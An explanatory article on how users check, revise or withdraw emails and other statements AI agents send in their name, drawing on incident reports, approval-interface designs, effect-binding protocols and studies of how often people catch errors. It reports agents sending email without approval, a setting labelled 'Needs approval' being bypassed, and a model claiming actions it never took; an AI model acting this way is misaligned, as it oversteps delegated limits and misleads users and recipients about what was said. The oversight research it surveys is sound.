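# Reviewing, revising and withdrawing what an AI agent says on a user's behalf

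## What it means for an AI agent to speak for someone

An AI agent is a language model that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, using other software such as a mail account, a calendar or a web browser. Delegated speech is any statement that an agent writes and delivers in the name of a person, called the user. It can be an email, a post, an opinion, a vote or an offer. The recipient is the person, organisation or other agent that receives the statement. Users can keep control over what agents say for them by checking a statement before it goes out, changing it later, or trying to take it back.

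### Two reports from 2026

In August 2026 Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the venture capital firm Moxxie Ventures, was testing Instinct, an invite-only assistant that connects to a user's email, messages and calendar. She wrote in a public post that it had sent a harmless email in her name "without checking with me first". She then cut off its access to her email account. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026), an article on a blog critical of AI products, quotes the post. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* dates the event to 21 August and cites a TechCrunch article. Spear Street Technology, the company behind Instinct, later said that it took early users' security concerns seriously and had made changes to prevent some actions. This response is consistent with Stanton's account but does not confirm that Instinct sent this particular email,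 so the evidence for the event is her own account.

The evidence is much weaker for a claim from the following month, when a Reddit user alleged that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from a linked Gmail account without permission. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reported the allegation on 20 September. Two days later, IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) traced its spread to an X user, Katie Miller, whose post of the Reddit screenshots had drawn more than 8.2 million views. The screenshots appear to show ChatGPT reporting that it had searched the account and sent a message. IBTimes UK noted that there was no independent evidence that any email was sent. ChatGPT's own report is weak evidence, because language models sometimes describe actions they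 never took. A copy in the account's sent folder would be far better evidence.

If Stanton's account is right, Instinct's error was sending the email without her permission. Nothing suggests that the email misstated her views. The opposite can also happen, when a user glances at a draft and approves it even though it promises something the user would never have agreed to. This is misrepresentation, a statement that differs from what the user thinks, knows or would have agreed to say. Requiring the agent to always ask first would have stopped Stanton's email, but it stops misrepresentation only if the user reads the draft and notices the problem.

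### Help with writing, and chatbots that speak for a company

People have used AI to write emails for years without letting it speak for them. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) makes the same distinction most people would. Asking a chatbot to draft an email is help with writing, while an agent can find the relevant information, write the email and send it. A user who gets help with writing still sends the email themselves, even if they wrote little of it. The AI Incident Database has an entry from November 2015 on inappropriate suggestions from Smart Reply, the Gmail feature that offers short ready-made answers. Those suggestions could embarrass Google, but a recipient saw one only if the user chose it and sent it.

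The distinction between drafting and delegated speech is less clear when an agent asks for approval. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes an example from OpenAI's launch of Dots, its personal agents. An early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. This is delegated speech, since the agent wrote and delivered the message, but the tester had as much power to refuse as someone with a draft in a chat window. Approval takes less effort than copying a draft into an email, which requires a person to handle the text at least once, so someone can approve a message with a tap without reading it. The dot had also raised the matter unprompted, so there was no request to check the result against.

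An airline's support chatbot speaks for the airline, which can check the chatbot's answers against its written policies. A personal agent's statements are harder to check because they have to match the views of one person, and nobody has written those views down in full. This difficulty is most obvious when the agent states an opinion, as on Habermolt, a platform where agents take part in deliberation for their users.

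### Why a statement is harder to delegate than a booking

Suppose a colleague writes to ask whether the user will chair a committee next year. The agent can look up the calendar, find what the user said about the last committee, and imitate the user's tone, but none of this settles whether the user wants the job. Anyone can check a flight booking against the instruction, and a programmer can test code that an agent has written, but the only full test of a statement of opinion or intention is to ask the user. The agent's memory, a stored record of facts about the user and their views, may be out of date. Sometimes the user has not yet formed a view, and the agent supplies one in its reply.

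Many statements an agent makes for a user, such as "The meeting is at three", are true or false whatever the user thinks. But ordinary emails mix checkable facts with small commitments ("happy to help", "that price works for us") that are easy to overlook. M.G. Siegler, a technology writer, lets several agents manage an inbox but refuses to let them write. Siegler (2026) explains in *Blame My AI Agent* that one reason is wanting to know what they are telling people and what the user might be signing up for.

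A mistake also affects the recipient, who acts on what they read. If the agent accepts the chair, the colleague stops looking for anyone else. By the time the user discovers the mistake a week later, the colleague has already suffered some of the harm, though they never chose to use the agent and may not know that one was involved.

The statement also stays on record. The AI Downside argues that reading email is recoverable and sending it is not, since after a bad email the user can only follow up awkwardly. This holds once someone has read the message, but a short delay before delivery gives the user a real chance to undo a send, and reading is not recoverable either if private mail has leaked. Agents have taken other permanent actions, such as deleting databases, but speech differs because the surviving copy belongs to someone else, who has good reason to take it at face value.

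### Where a user can step in

How much a user can do about a bad statement depends heavily on how the agent is set up. This is the main finding of *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents. The team started with 3,754 records from two public repositories of AI incidents, narrowed them to 950 candidates, and kept 695 in which the failure arose between a deployed agent and the people using or encountering it. From these they identified 12 failure modes in three stages: during the interaction, when the agent is wrong, and over time. One mode, boundary violation, covers agents that reach or act beyond what users understood they had delegated. Stanton's email seems to fit this mode, although she reported it after the team took its snapshot of the records in June 2026.

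They also coded each incident for autonomy. In the low band, the user takes part in every contribution the agent makes. In the high band, the agent leads, and the user delegates the task, approves proposals or watches. All 12 failure modes appeared in both bands, so limiting an agent's autonomy does not rule out any of them, though it does affect what the user can know, see, stop and undo when a failure occurs.

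The two bands are too coarse for delegated speech. A user who approves each email and a user who reads about the emails afterwards can both fall in the high band, though the difference matters a great deal when the agent is about to say something false. Wang and colleagues explain that incident reports rarely record approval requirements consistently enough for finer coding. The corpus also can't show how common any failure is, because both repositories collect publicly reported cases, and most harmless but unapproved emails presumably never reach the press. The team also checked 280 of the 2,775 records the search passed over and found 23 that belonged in the corpus. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 incidents in all. Since all 23 fitted an existing mode, the list of modes seems more reliable than any count of cases.

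The team observes that practitioners often have to choose between letting an agent run until it finishes and approving every step. When an agent speaks on a user's behalf, the user can step in at four points, and a product can combine them.

| Point | What the user does | If the user does nothing | Nearest level of automation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules set in advance | States what the agent may say or send without asking | The maker's defaults apply | None: the rule selects the level |
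| Review before sending | Reads a draft or approval prompt, then allows, edits or refuses it | Nothing goes out | 5 |
| Hold period | Stops the message during a delay | The message goes out | 6 |
| Correction afterwards | Revises or withdraws the statement | The statement stands | 7 to 9 |

The levels in the last column come from a ten-step scale that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does all the work. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options or recommends one, and the person acts. Writing help falls roughly in this range. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before going ahead. From level 7 up, it acts without waiting for the person. At level 7 it always reports what it did, at level 8 it reports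 only if the person asks, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the person.

Level 5, review before sending, and level 6, a hold period, can look almost identical on a screen, with the same draft and the same buttons. But if the user is asleep, a reply awaiting review stays unsent until morning, and an offer with a deadline may lapse. With a hold period, the reply goes out on time even if it is wrong. Neither level is safer for every message, because the person waiting for an answer also draws conclusions from silence.

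A standing rule can put different sentences at different levels, sometimes within the same email. For example, "confirm meeting times yourself, but ask me before mentioning money" puts sentences about meeting times at level 7 and sentences about money at level 5. Of the four, rules take the least effort for a busy user, but they depend most on foresight, since the user has to imagine the bad message before the agent writes it. Correction afterwards needs no foresight, but the user has to find out that the statement exists. With an agent at level 8 or 9, that depends on luck or the user's own diligence.

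The scale fits delegated speech imperfectly. Research on supervisory control, as Wang and colleagues point out, dealt with trained operators of machines with fixed functions, whereas personal agents take open-ended requests in everyday language from untrained users. The scale also covers only the user and the agent, not the recipient. A level 7 agent meets the scale's requirements if it promptly tells its user about a mistaken email, even though the recipient still believes what the email said.

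### What current agents ask before they send

By default, most makers have users review messages before an agent sends them, but let users loosen this requirement. OpenAI's help page *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings that users may see for connected accounts. "Always ask" prompts the user even before ChatGPT reads anything. "Allow read actions" prompts only before changes. "Allow low-risk actions" permits actions the system rates as low risk, while riskier ones may need confirmation or be refused. "Allow all actions" removes further prompts. This last setting is not in the standard account-wide menu but may be available for a single app or account. Some approval prompts also include an "Always allow" button, so a user who meant to approve only one message can create a standing rule by tapping it.

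OpenAI's examples of actions that may need additional review include sending an email, message, comment or invitation, as well as purchases and deletions. The reasons for extra review are that an action can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. All three can apply to an email, but none concerns whether the email says what the user thinks. It is hard to see how software could assess that without asking the user.

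Dots launched on 29 September 2026, and the launch material that Reynar quotes says a dot uses only read-only tools for background research it does unasked. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) states that users define what their dots may do alone, with a feature named Custom Rules for preferences, and that a separate check takes place before a dot acts. Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reports that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature go ahead with the user's approval. OpenAI's workplace agents need human approval by default for actions that change or send something, but OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* adds that an agent's author can configure this. An employee who uses a colleague's agent may therefore depend on the colleague's choice about approval.

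Mistral, a French AI company, describes a stricter default in *Safety and approvals*. Its Work agent stops for approval before any action that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something. Anthropic's Claude can send, reply to and forward Gmail messages without approval if someone enables that option, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor. As of August 2026, the summary mentioned no actual incidents. Egbon (2026), in *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, advises users against letting Claude send messages without approval.

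In late November 2026, Siegler was comparing Meta's Muse, Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet as a user, and occasionally trying Google's Gemini Spark, which Google had just renamed Tasks. The new agents sometimes draft replies unprompted. Siegler rejects every draft because reviewing them is tedious and because of worry about what an agent might be promising, not because the drafts are bad.

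## Interfaces for checking a message before it is sent

Suppose that overnight the agent reads a message from Priya, the colleague who wants a new committee chair, checks the calendar and drafts a reply: "Thanks for thinking of me. I'd be happy to chair the committee next year. I'm free on Thursday to talk through the handover, and I've attached last year's minutes." The agent addresses the reply to Priya, copies in the committee's mailing list and picks the user's work account to send it from. The user has never told anyone whether they want the job.

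So far the agent has only produced a tool call, a structured request to the mail software, and nothing has left the account. The operation is "send", and its arguments are the recipients, text and attachments. When a message is reviewed before sending, other software holds the call while an interface prompts the user for a decision. The user might approve the message, which releases it, or edit it by hand. They might ask the agent for a rewrite and give a reason, or reject the message, which leaves Priya without an answer. They might also allow all messages of this kind, which releases this one and creates a standing rule for later ones. Designs differ mainly in which of these responses they offer and how early they prompt the user.

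### Approving a plan, then an action

A user can check an agent's plan before the agent drafts a message. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research whose agents work mostly in a web browser. The system asks a question if the request is unclear, then displays a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps, ask for changes in a chat box or request a new plan. The agents start work only when the user presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept".

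For Priya's message, the plan might be to check the calendar, reply accepting the role and attach the minutes. A user who doesn't want the role can change "accepting" to "declining" in a few seconds. But if the step were just "reply to Priya", the user could approve the plan without learning what the answer would be. The agent may also depart from the plan. Twelve people tried Magentic-UI for an hour each, on tasks such as ordering a pizza and comparing ticket prices. Seven described editing plans, usually to add personal preferences, and three were disappointed that the agent did not incorporate their changes.

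Magentic-UI's other control is a yes-or-no prompt just before an action. Developers label each type of action in advance as always, never or possibly irreversible. The user gets a prompt before a file upload, which is always irreversible, but not before scrolling, which never is. For actions that may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to show the prompt. Sending an email from a webmail page involves clicking a button, so the model would presumably decide whether the user gets to see the reply to Priya before it is sent.

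A yes-or-no prompt works better for approving a payment than a paragraph. If a user wants to remove one sentence from a draft, such as a mistaken statement that they would be happy to chair, they must either reject the whole draft or send it with the mistake. Four of the twelve participants asked for a third option when these prompts appeared. Three found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan after requesting the change themselves. Half saw no need for a prompt before the agent added something to a shopping cart, but several wanted one before payments, and one participant wanted a prompt before the agent sent emails.

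### Editing the draft, whole or sentence by sentence

An editable draft lets people fix a single bad sentence, provided they use the option. The best figures come from writing assistance, where the person still presses send. In *Content-Driven Local Response*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 126 people answer nine invented emails on their own phones, three with each of three interfaces. With one interface, participants typed everything. With another, a language model wrote the whole reply, with or without a short prompt from the participant, who could then edit it.

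The third interface let participants reply sentence by sentence. They tapped a sentence in the incoming email, then typed an answer or picked one of six suggestions, two accepting, two declining and two neutral. A second screen joined the answers into a message. Participants could then have the model polish the message, with its changes highlighted for approval. With Priya's email, the user would tap her question about the committee and see both "yes" and "no" among the suggestions. This is an advantage over a finished draft, which shows only the answer the agent chose.

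Participants sent 77.8% of the whole-message replies without editing them by hand. When they did edit, they typed about twelve words. They also made no changes to 92.3% of the sentence suggestions they accepted. Participants may still have read the emails they didn't edit. They turned down 28% of the first whole-message drafts and asked for another, and for 82% of emails they typed a prompt before seeing any draft.

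Each task came with a briefing, not shown to the model, on what the reply had to include. A key point was missing from 13% of the typed replies, 18% of the whole-message replies and 23% of the sentence-by-sentence ones. Only the sentence-by-sentence figure differed reliably from the other two. One likely reason for the higher rate is that participants chose most suggestions without typing anything first, so the model had no input from them about what to write. When participants had the model write a full reply without any input, 49% of the 83 emails missed a key point.

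The study used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. A current agent with access to the user's calendar would get more of the facts right, though it could still accept a job the user doesn't want. An edit box lets the user correct the message but doesn't show which sentence needs fixing.

### AgentClick's review page

Many agents, including Claude Code, run in a terminal, a text window where reasoning, tool logs and drafts scroll past in one stream. To change a sentence there, the user types an instruction to the agent. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026), presented at a conference in San Jose in May 2026, offers a web page for this work instead.

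When the agent reaches a step with consequences, it submits a proposal to a small server, which opens a review session in the user's browser. The email page shows the inbox, the full incoming message and the draft reply together. Each paragraph of the draft has its own controls for editing, rewriting and deleting, and the agent can update the draft while the user works on it. The email is sent only after the user confirms. Similar pages exist for code and for plans, where each step is a card that the user can edit, move or remove.

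If the user changes or deletes something and gives a reason, AgentClick records the feedback in a file named MEMORY.md, which the agent reads in later sessions. In one demonstration, Claude Code drafted a stiff, formal reply about a presentation. The user selected a paragraph and asked for a lighter style with emoji. The agent rewrote it, and the user confirmed the change. The agent then answered the next email in the lighter style without further instruction.

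If the agent remembers why a user changed a message, the user doesn't have to make the same correction every day. The reason is more useful to the agent than the edit alone. If the user deletes "I'd be happy to chair the committee", the agent can't tell whether they dislike the wording or don't want the job. But the agent can also apply a reason too broadly. "Use emoji" suits a message to a friend but not a letter to a regulator, and "I'm too busy to chair anything" may be true only until the summer. AgentClick helps by letting users inspect the agent's memory and review proposed updates before it saves them, although this gives users more to check.

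The evidence for AgentClick consists of three demonstrations by its developers. In one, a user opened the page on a phone, edited a paragraph of an email and confirmed it, and an agent on a remote server sent the email. The demonstrations show that the system works, but there was no controlled user study to test whether people catch more mistakes with it than with a plain prompt.

### What the user needs to see

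Some approval prompts don't show what the user is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Similarly, with an email prompt like "Allow this agent to use Gmail?", the user gives permission to send a message without seeing it.

To give meaningful consent to a reply, the user needs to see its exact text, because a summary such as "accepts Priya's invitation" can leave out an offer to meet on Thursday. They also need to see every recipient, including anyone copied, since a message to a mailing list is harder to take back than one sent only to Priya. They need to be able to open any attachment, because a file name doesn't show which version of the minutes is attached or what else the file contains. The prompt should show the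 sending account, since a statement from a work address can look like the employer's. It should also show whether the user can still stop the message after approving it, for example during a hold period.

Software practitioners had similar concerns in the interviews and survey behind *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They wanted to know whether an action matched their request, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

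If the agent writes the approval prompt, the user approves the agent's description of its action, which may be wrong. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, October 2026) proposes that separate software should build the approval card directly from the tool call. The card names every recipient in its title, flags anyone the user has never written to, makes hidden characters visible and shortens long text with a button to expand it. The agent's explanation appears in a collapsed box labeled "untrusted".

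In a test of the difference, 15 language models approved or refused requests, some of which departed from what the user had asked for. The models refused 30% of these bad requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% with the card. They also refused 16% of the harmless requests shown on the card, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text; without those refusals, the figure would be about 2%. The results show how much a description can leave out, since even an attentive approver can't object to a recipient who isn't listed. They are little evidence of how carefully people read, which is the subject of the next section.

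A message may also look harmless until the user sees it beside earlier ones. For example, the agent may have told another colleague last week that the user would be on leave next year. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) includes a prompt design that links the proposed action to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined effect.

### Sending exactly what the user approved

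A message can change after the user approves it and before it is delivered. The agent might retry after an error, or redraft because Priya has written again. If the software has recorded only that the user approved, it may apply that approval to different text. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software frameworks that developers use to build agents. Of the eight approval mechanisms they could test for changes made after approval, three prevented such changes, one partly prevented them, and four failed to. In five cases, an approved action could also run twice if the software returned to an earlier saved state, so Priya would get the same email twice.

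Banks have dealt with this problem already. European payment rules tie the code that authorises a remote payment to the amount and the payee, so a change to either cancels the code. Kodathala and colleagues apply the same idea, which they call effect binding, to everything an agent does. Their system works as follows:

1. The agent sends its tool call to a gateway, a program on a separate machine that holds the passwords or keys for the mail account.
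2. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form, Δ, which includes the operation, the recipients and all the other arguments. It then computes a fingerprint, h = H(JCS(Δ)). JCS is a fixed way of writing structured data as text, and H is SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a short string. If a single word of the email changes, so does h.
3. If the gateway's rules call for approval, it shows the user a card on their phone, built from Δ. The agent receives only a reference number.
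4. When the user approves, the phone signs a value computed from h, the reference number and a one-time random number. It signs with a passkey, a secret key that the agent cannot reach.
5. The gateway checks the signature and carries out its own stored copy of the call, once. If the agent resubmits the call with different text, the fingerprints don't match and nothing goes out.

The team used Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to prove that the system carries out only approved calls and uses each approval once. The first proof assumes that the person decides based on the card and ignores the agent's explanation.

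With binding in place, agents completed all 97 ordinary tasks in a standard benchmark, and the system blocked no legitimate actions. It issued an average of 0.75 prompts per task, ranging from 0.3 to 1.6 across the benchmark's four task groups. The gateway took about 3.5 milliseconds to respond to a call that needed approval, excluding network delays and the user's response time. The approvers were simulated, so these results don't show how long people would take or how they would feel about the prompts. The separate phone added no measurable protection over a trusted prompt on the agent's own computer, though none of the experiments tampered with that computer's display. Products could therefore adopt binding without requiring a second device.

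If the user edits the draft, the approval has to cover the edited version, so it can be bound to the text only after the last edit. AgentClick, as its developers describe it, notifies the agent that the user has approved the email and leaves the agent to send it, so the user relies on the agent to send the approved version.

Kodathala and colleagues' system also lets users "allow similar" actions. This permission keeps recipients and accounts fixed, limits the number of uses and expires, but it lets free text vary up to a maximum length. That makes sense for the note on a bank transfer. For email, it fixes the recipient but not the content of the message, so after one approved reply the agent could write to Priya again and say something quite different.

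### What surveys of existing agents found

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agents on the market as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while working, 16 let users limit what the agent could access, and 14 accepted written rules. None relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action matched the user's intent. The survey also found that "always allow" buttons widen an agent's permissions over time, with no principled way to narrow them again.

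Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined the interfaces of 22 agents and identified six recurring patterns. Four are relevant to email: visible plans and actions, ways to interrupt the agent or take over, custom rules about when the agent should ask the user, and memory that users can inspect and edit. A fifth, "watch mode", requires the user to supervise the agent directly on sensitive sites such as email clients, though Feng and colleagues point out that a person can watch without paying attention. The sixth shows users that the agent is working in an isolated environment, but few systems show whether that environment is still isolated.

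A setting may not do what its label suggests. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). With Claude's permission for creating email drafts set to "Needs approval", Claude created a draft without asking, and a log entry recorded that no approval was required. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. The direct harm was small because nobody received an email, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect a prompt. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and users could not turn the prompts off. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and could open Gmail without asking. These products change quickly, and OpenAI's help page now lists several levels of approval for connected apps.

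Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research proposals for letting users set permissions, and only six clearly allowed users to change or revoke a permission later. Their classification covers how users state what an agent may do and how software enforces it, but has no category for changing the content of an action before approving it. That fits a field concerned mostly with security, where the usual question is whether an action should happen at all. With email, the user often wants the message sent, but with different wording. The frameworks that Kodathala and colleagues audited are no more help, because they generally let each developer decide what the prompt displays.

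### Time and interruptions

Approving every action an agent takes can be quick, at least when there is little to read. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including messages, travel and purchases. People who approved every action spent 142 seconds, about 8 seconds per prompt. In a second group, a language model handled some actions and referred the other 10 to the user, which took 120 seconds. Prompts fell by 44% but time by only 16%, perhaps because the remaining decisions were harder. A third group set rules first and then saw 10.9 prompts on average. They spent 129 seconds including setup, not reliably less than the first group's time. Of the 35 people in this third group, 31 chose a rule that told the agent to ask them about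 sending or publishing information.

These prompts were short descriptions of actions, and eight seconds is not enough to read most emails. The whole-message replies in Zindulka and colleagues' study averaged 536 characters, or roughly 90 words, which takes most people over 20 seconds to read. They were also 77% longer than the replies people typed themselves, so an agent that writes at length saves its user typing but gives them more to check.

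| Design | What the user approves | What the user can change | Time and interruptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes-or-no prompt | One action | Nothing | About 8 seconds per action in Yan's simulation |
| Plan approved as a whole | The steps, before the wording exists | Any step | One early stop, often with more prompts later |
| Editable draft | The whole message | Any of the text | 2.03 minutes per email in Zindulka and colleagues' study |
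| Sentence-by-sentence reply | Answers to chosen sentences, then the message | Each answer and the final text | 2.95 minutes per email in the same study |
| Review page | The message, shown with the email it answers | Any paragraph, with a reason | No timings; the user has to open a separate page |

The times per email were measured from opening the incoming message to sending the reply, so they are not directly comparable with Yan's figure. Typing a reply by hand took 3.20 minutes. Whole-message drafting saved 70 seconds. The sentence-by-sentence design saved little time, and the difference was not statistically reliable. Of the participants, 62 preferred whole messages and 55 preferred sentences. Those who preferred whole messages mostly mentioned efficiency, while those who preferred sentences were much more likely to mention control.

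Besides spending time on the prompt, the user has to stop what they are doing and remember what the agent was working on. Some participants in the Magentic-UI study found this easy because of the system's summaries, but two had trouble picking up a task again after leaving it. Two others wanted the agent to save up its questions and ask them together. This would reduce interruptions, but people like Priya would wait longer for an answer.

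Five of the twelve participants wanted the agent to ask more questions when a task was unclear. For the committee email, this is probably the easiest check for the user, who can answer "Do you want to chair it?" in a second without reading a draft. The user would still need to look at the finished message to notice that the mailing list is copied.

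## Whether people catch errors when asked to approve

The most direct test of review before sending would plant errors in some of the messages that people's own agents draft, then count how many errors people stop. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest evidence comes from doctors who check drafted replies to patients. Larger studies cover programmers approving commands and people checking an agent's finished work.

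### Doctors checking drafted replies

Many health systems use a language model to draft answers to messages that patients send through an online portal linked to their medical records. A doctor reads the draft, changes it if necessary and sends it under their own name. A user who finds a drafted reply to Priya is in much the same position as the doctor, although a patient usually wants medical facts and Priya wants to know what the user has decided.

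*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit the drafts before sending them. Four drafts contained a serious error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four: a misspelled medication name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication, as a stomach bug.

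In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, they missed the errors in two thirds of the flawed drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the one involving a child's emergency. Only one physician corrected all four.

The miss rates were strikingly similar, even though the misspelling was on the page and a doctor could notice the blood clot only by reading the patient's message and realising what the reply left out. But with 20 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference between the two kinds of error.

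Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the flawed drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least four physicians per draft must have changed something else and left the error in place. An edited message is therefore weak evidence that someone checked it. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use.

The study had no comparison group, so the results don't show how much of the problem comes from AI drafting. Some of these doctors might have overlooked the blood clot when writing their own reply or checking a nurse's draft. The patients were also fictitious. In practice, doctors might read more carefully than they did in the study if they know the child, or less carefully if they have a full waiting room.

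For delegated speech, the results probably overstate how often people would miss some errors. A user who reads "I'd be happy to chair the committee" doesn't need medical knowledge to see that it's wrong, because they know whether they want to chair it. Omissions are harder to catch. Participants in Zindulka and colleagues' study sent replies that left out key points from their briefing.

### Programmers approving commands

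Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks programmers to approve many commands before it runs them. They approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Careful reviewers could have the same approval rate, since they would approve 97 of every 100 commands if 97 were harmless, and Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. To test whether people are paying attention, a researcher has to include a command that a careful reader would refuse.

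Anthropic tested this with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

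Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these figures to explain why an automated check would replace most prompts by default. The testers were also working in an environment built for the study, so a bad command couldn't have destroyed their own work. People with their own projects at risk would presumably refuse more often, but this seems unlikely to account for the whole gap between 13.6% and an acceptable rate. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when the dangerous prompt appeared. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the fall could be due to a higher share of quick clickers among those who got that far.

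Programmers' own accounts suggest that they become less careful about approvals. In a survey of 107 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people are reluctant to admit it. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. But about three quarters of the practitioners said they were more careful when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they were more careful when a request was unexpected.

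Many people turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents misusing files. User review was a factor in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let actions through automatically. In most of these cases, the user didn't misjudge the particular action, because they never saw a prompt for it.

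Claude Code's users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presents for approval. One likely reason is that users can compare what a plan is meant to achieve with what they want, whereas interpreting a shell command takes technical knowledge. But the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors, because people also reject plans when they think of another step or change their minds, and Anthropic gives no figure for the bad plans they approved.

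Plain language may help with single actions too. In Yan's simulated day, 7 of the 18 actions went beyond what the participants' assigned tasks required. People who approved every action individually refused 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the required actions. The prompts described each action in ordinary words, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and people distinguished between actions. Only 7 of 34 let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, but 30 of 34 let it call the airport to confirm a flight.

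Some of those 30 approvals may not have been mistakes, because many travellers would be glad of the call even though nobody had asked for it. The public post is better evidence about delegated speech, and a fifth of the participants approved that statement although the user had never requested it. The rate was higher among participants who had first written standing rules. Of the 31 whose rule told the agent to ask before sending or publishing anything, 15 approved the post when the agent did ask. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study wasn't designed to test this, and Yan recruited some of that group later than the others.

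### Looking for mistakes in finished work

A user who comes back to an overnight draft has to judge finished work and may know little about how the agent produced it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of this situation at Microsoft with Magentic-UI, the web agent described earlier, and reported them in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

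In the first, participants used the agent to order a pizza, collect recipes and work out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. This happened to six people, and three noticed. Another participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a food order, although the cart contained two.

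The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. Several participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked sensible. One wrote that they could follow a similar process themselves.

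For the third study, the team built a new interface that showed the requirements and assumptions, with links to the supporting screenshots, and compared it with the ordinary one. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the ordinary one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The paper's averages imply that participants identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new one.

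The new interface made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, with an average of 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 for the old one. The green ticks beside the requirements followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a tick. With 12 participants, all the estimates are imprecise. The time saving could be due to chance, and the confidence result only just excludes no effect. Still, the confidence result is a reason to be wary of an email prompt that reassures the user with a row of ticks.

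*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found similar overconfidence in a larger study. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, the code passed the checks but had a hidden defect. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions, so passing them didn't guarantee that the code was correct.

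Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which the team had results. In four fifths of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily noticed the defects that made a check fail. When people review an email, spelling software may underline a typo, but no similar check warns them that a sincere-sounding sentence is false.

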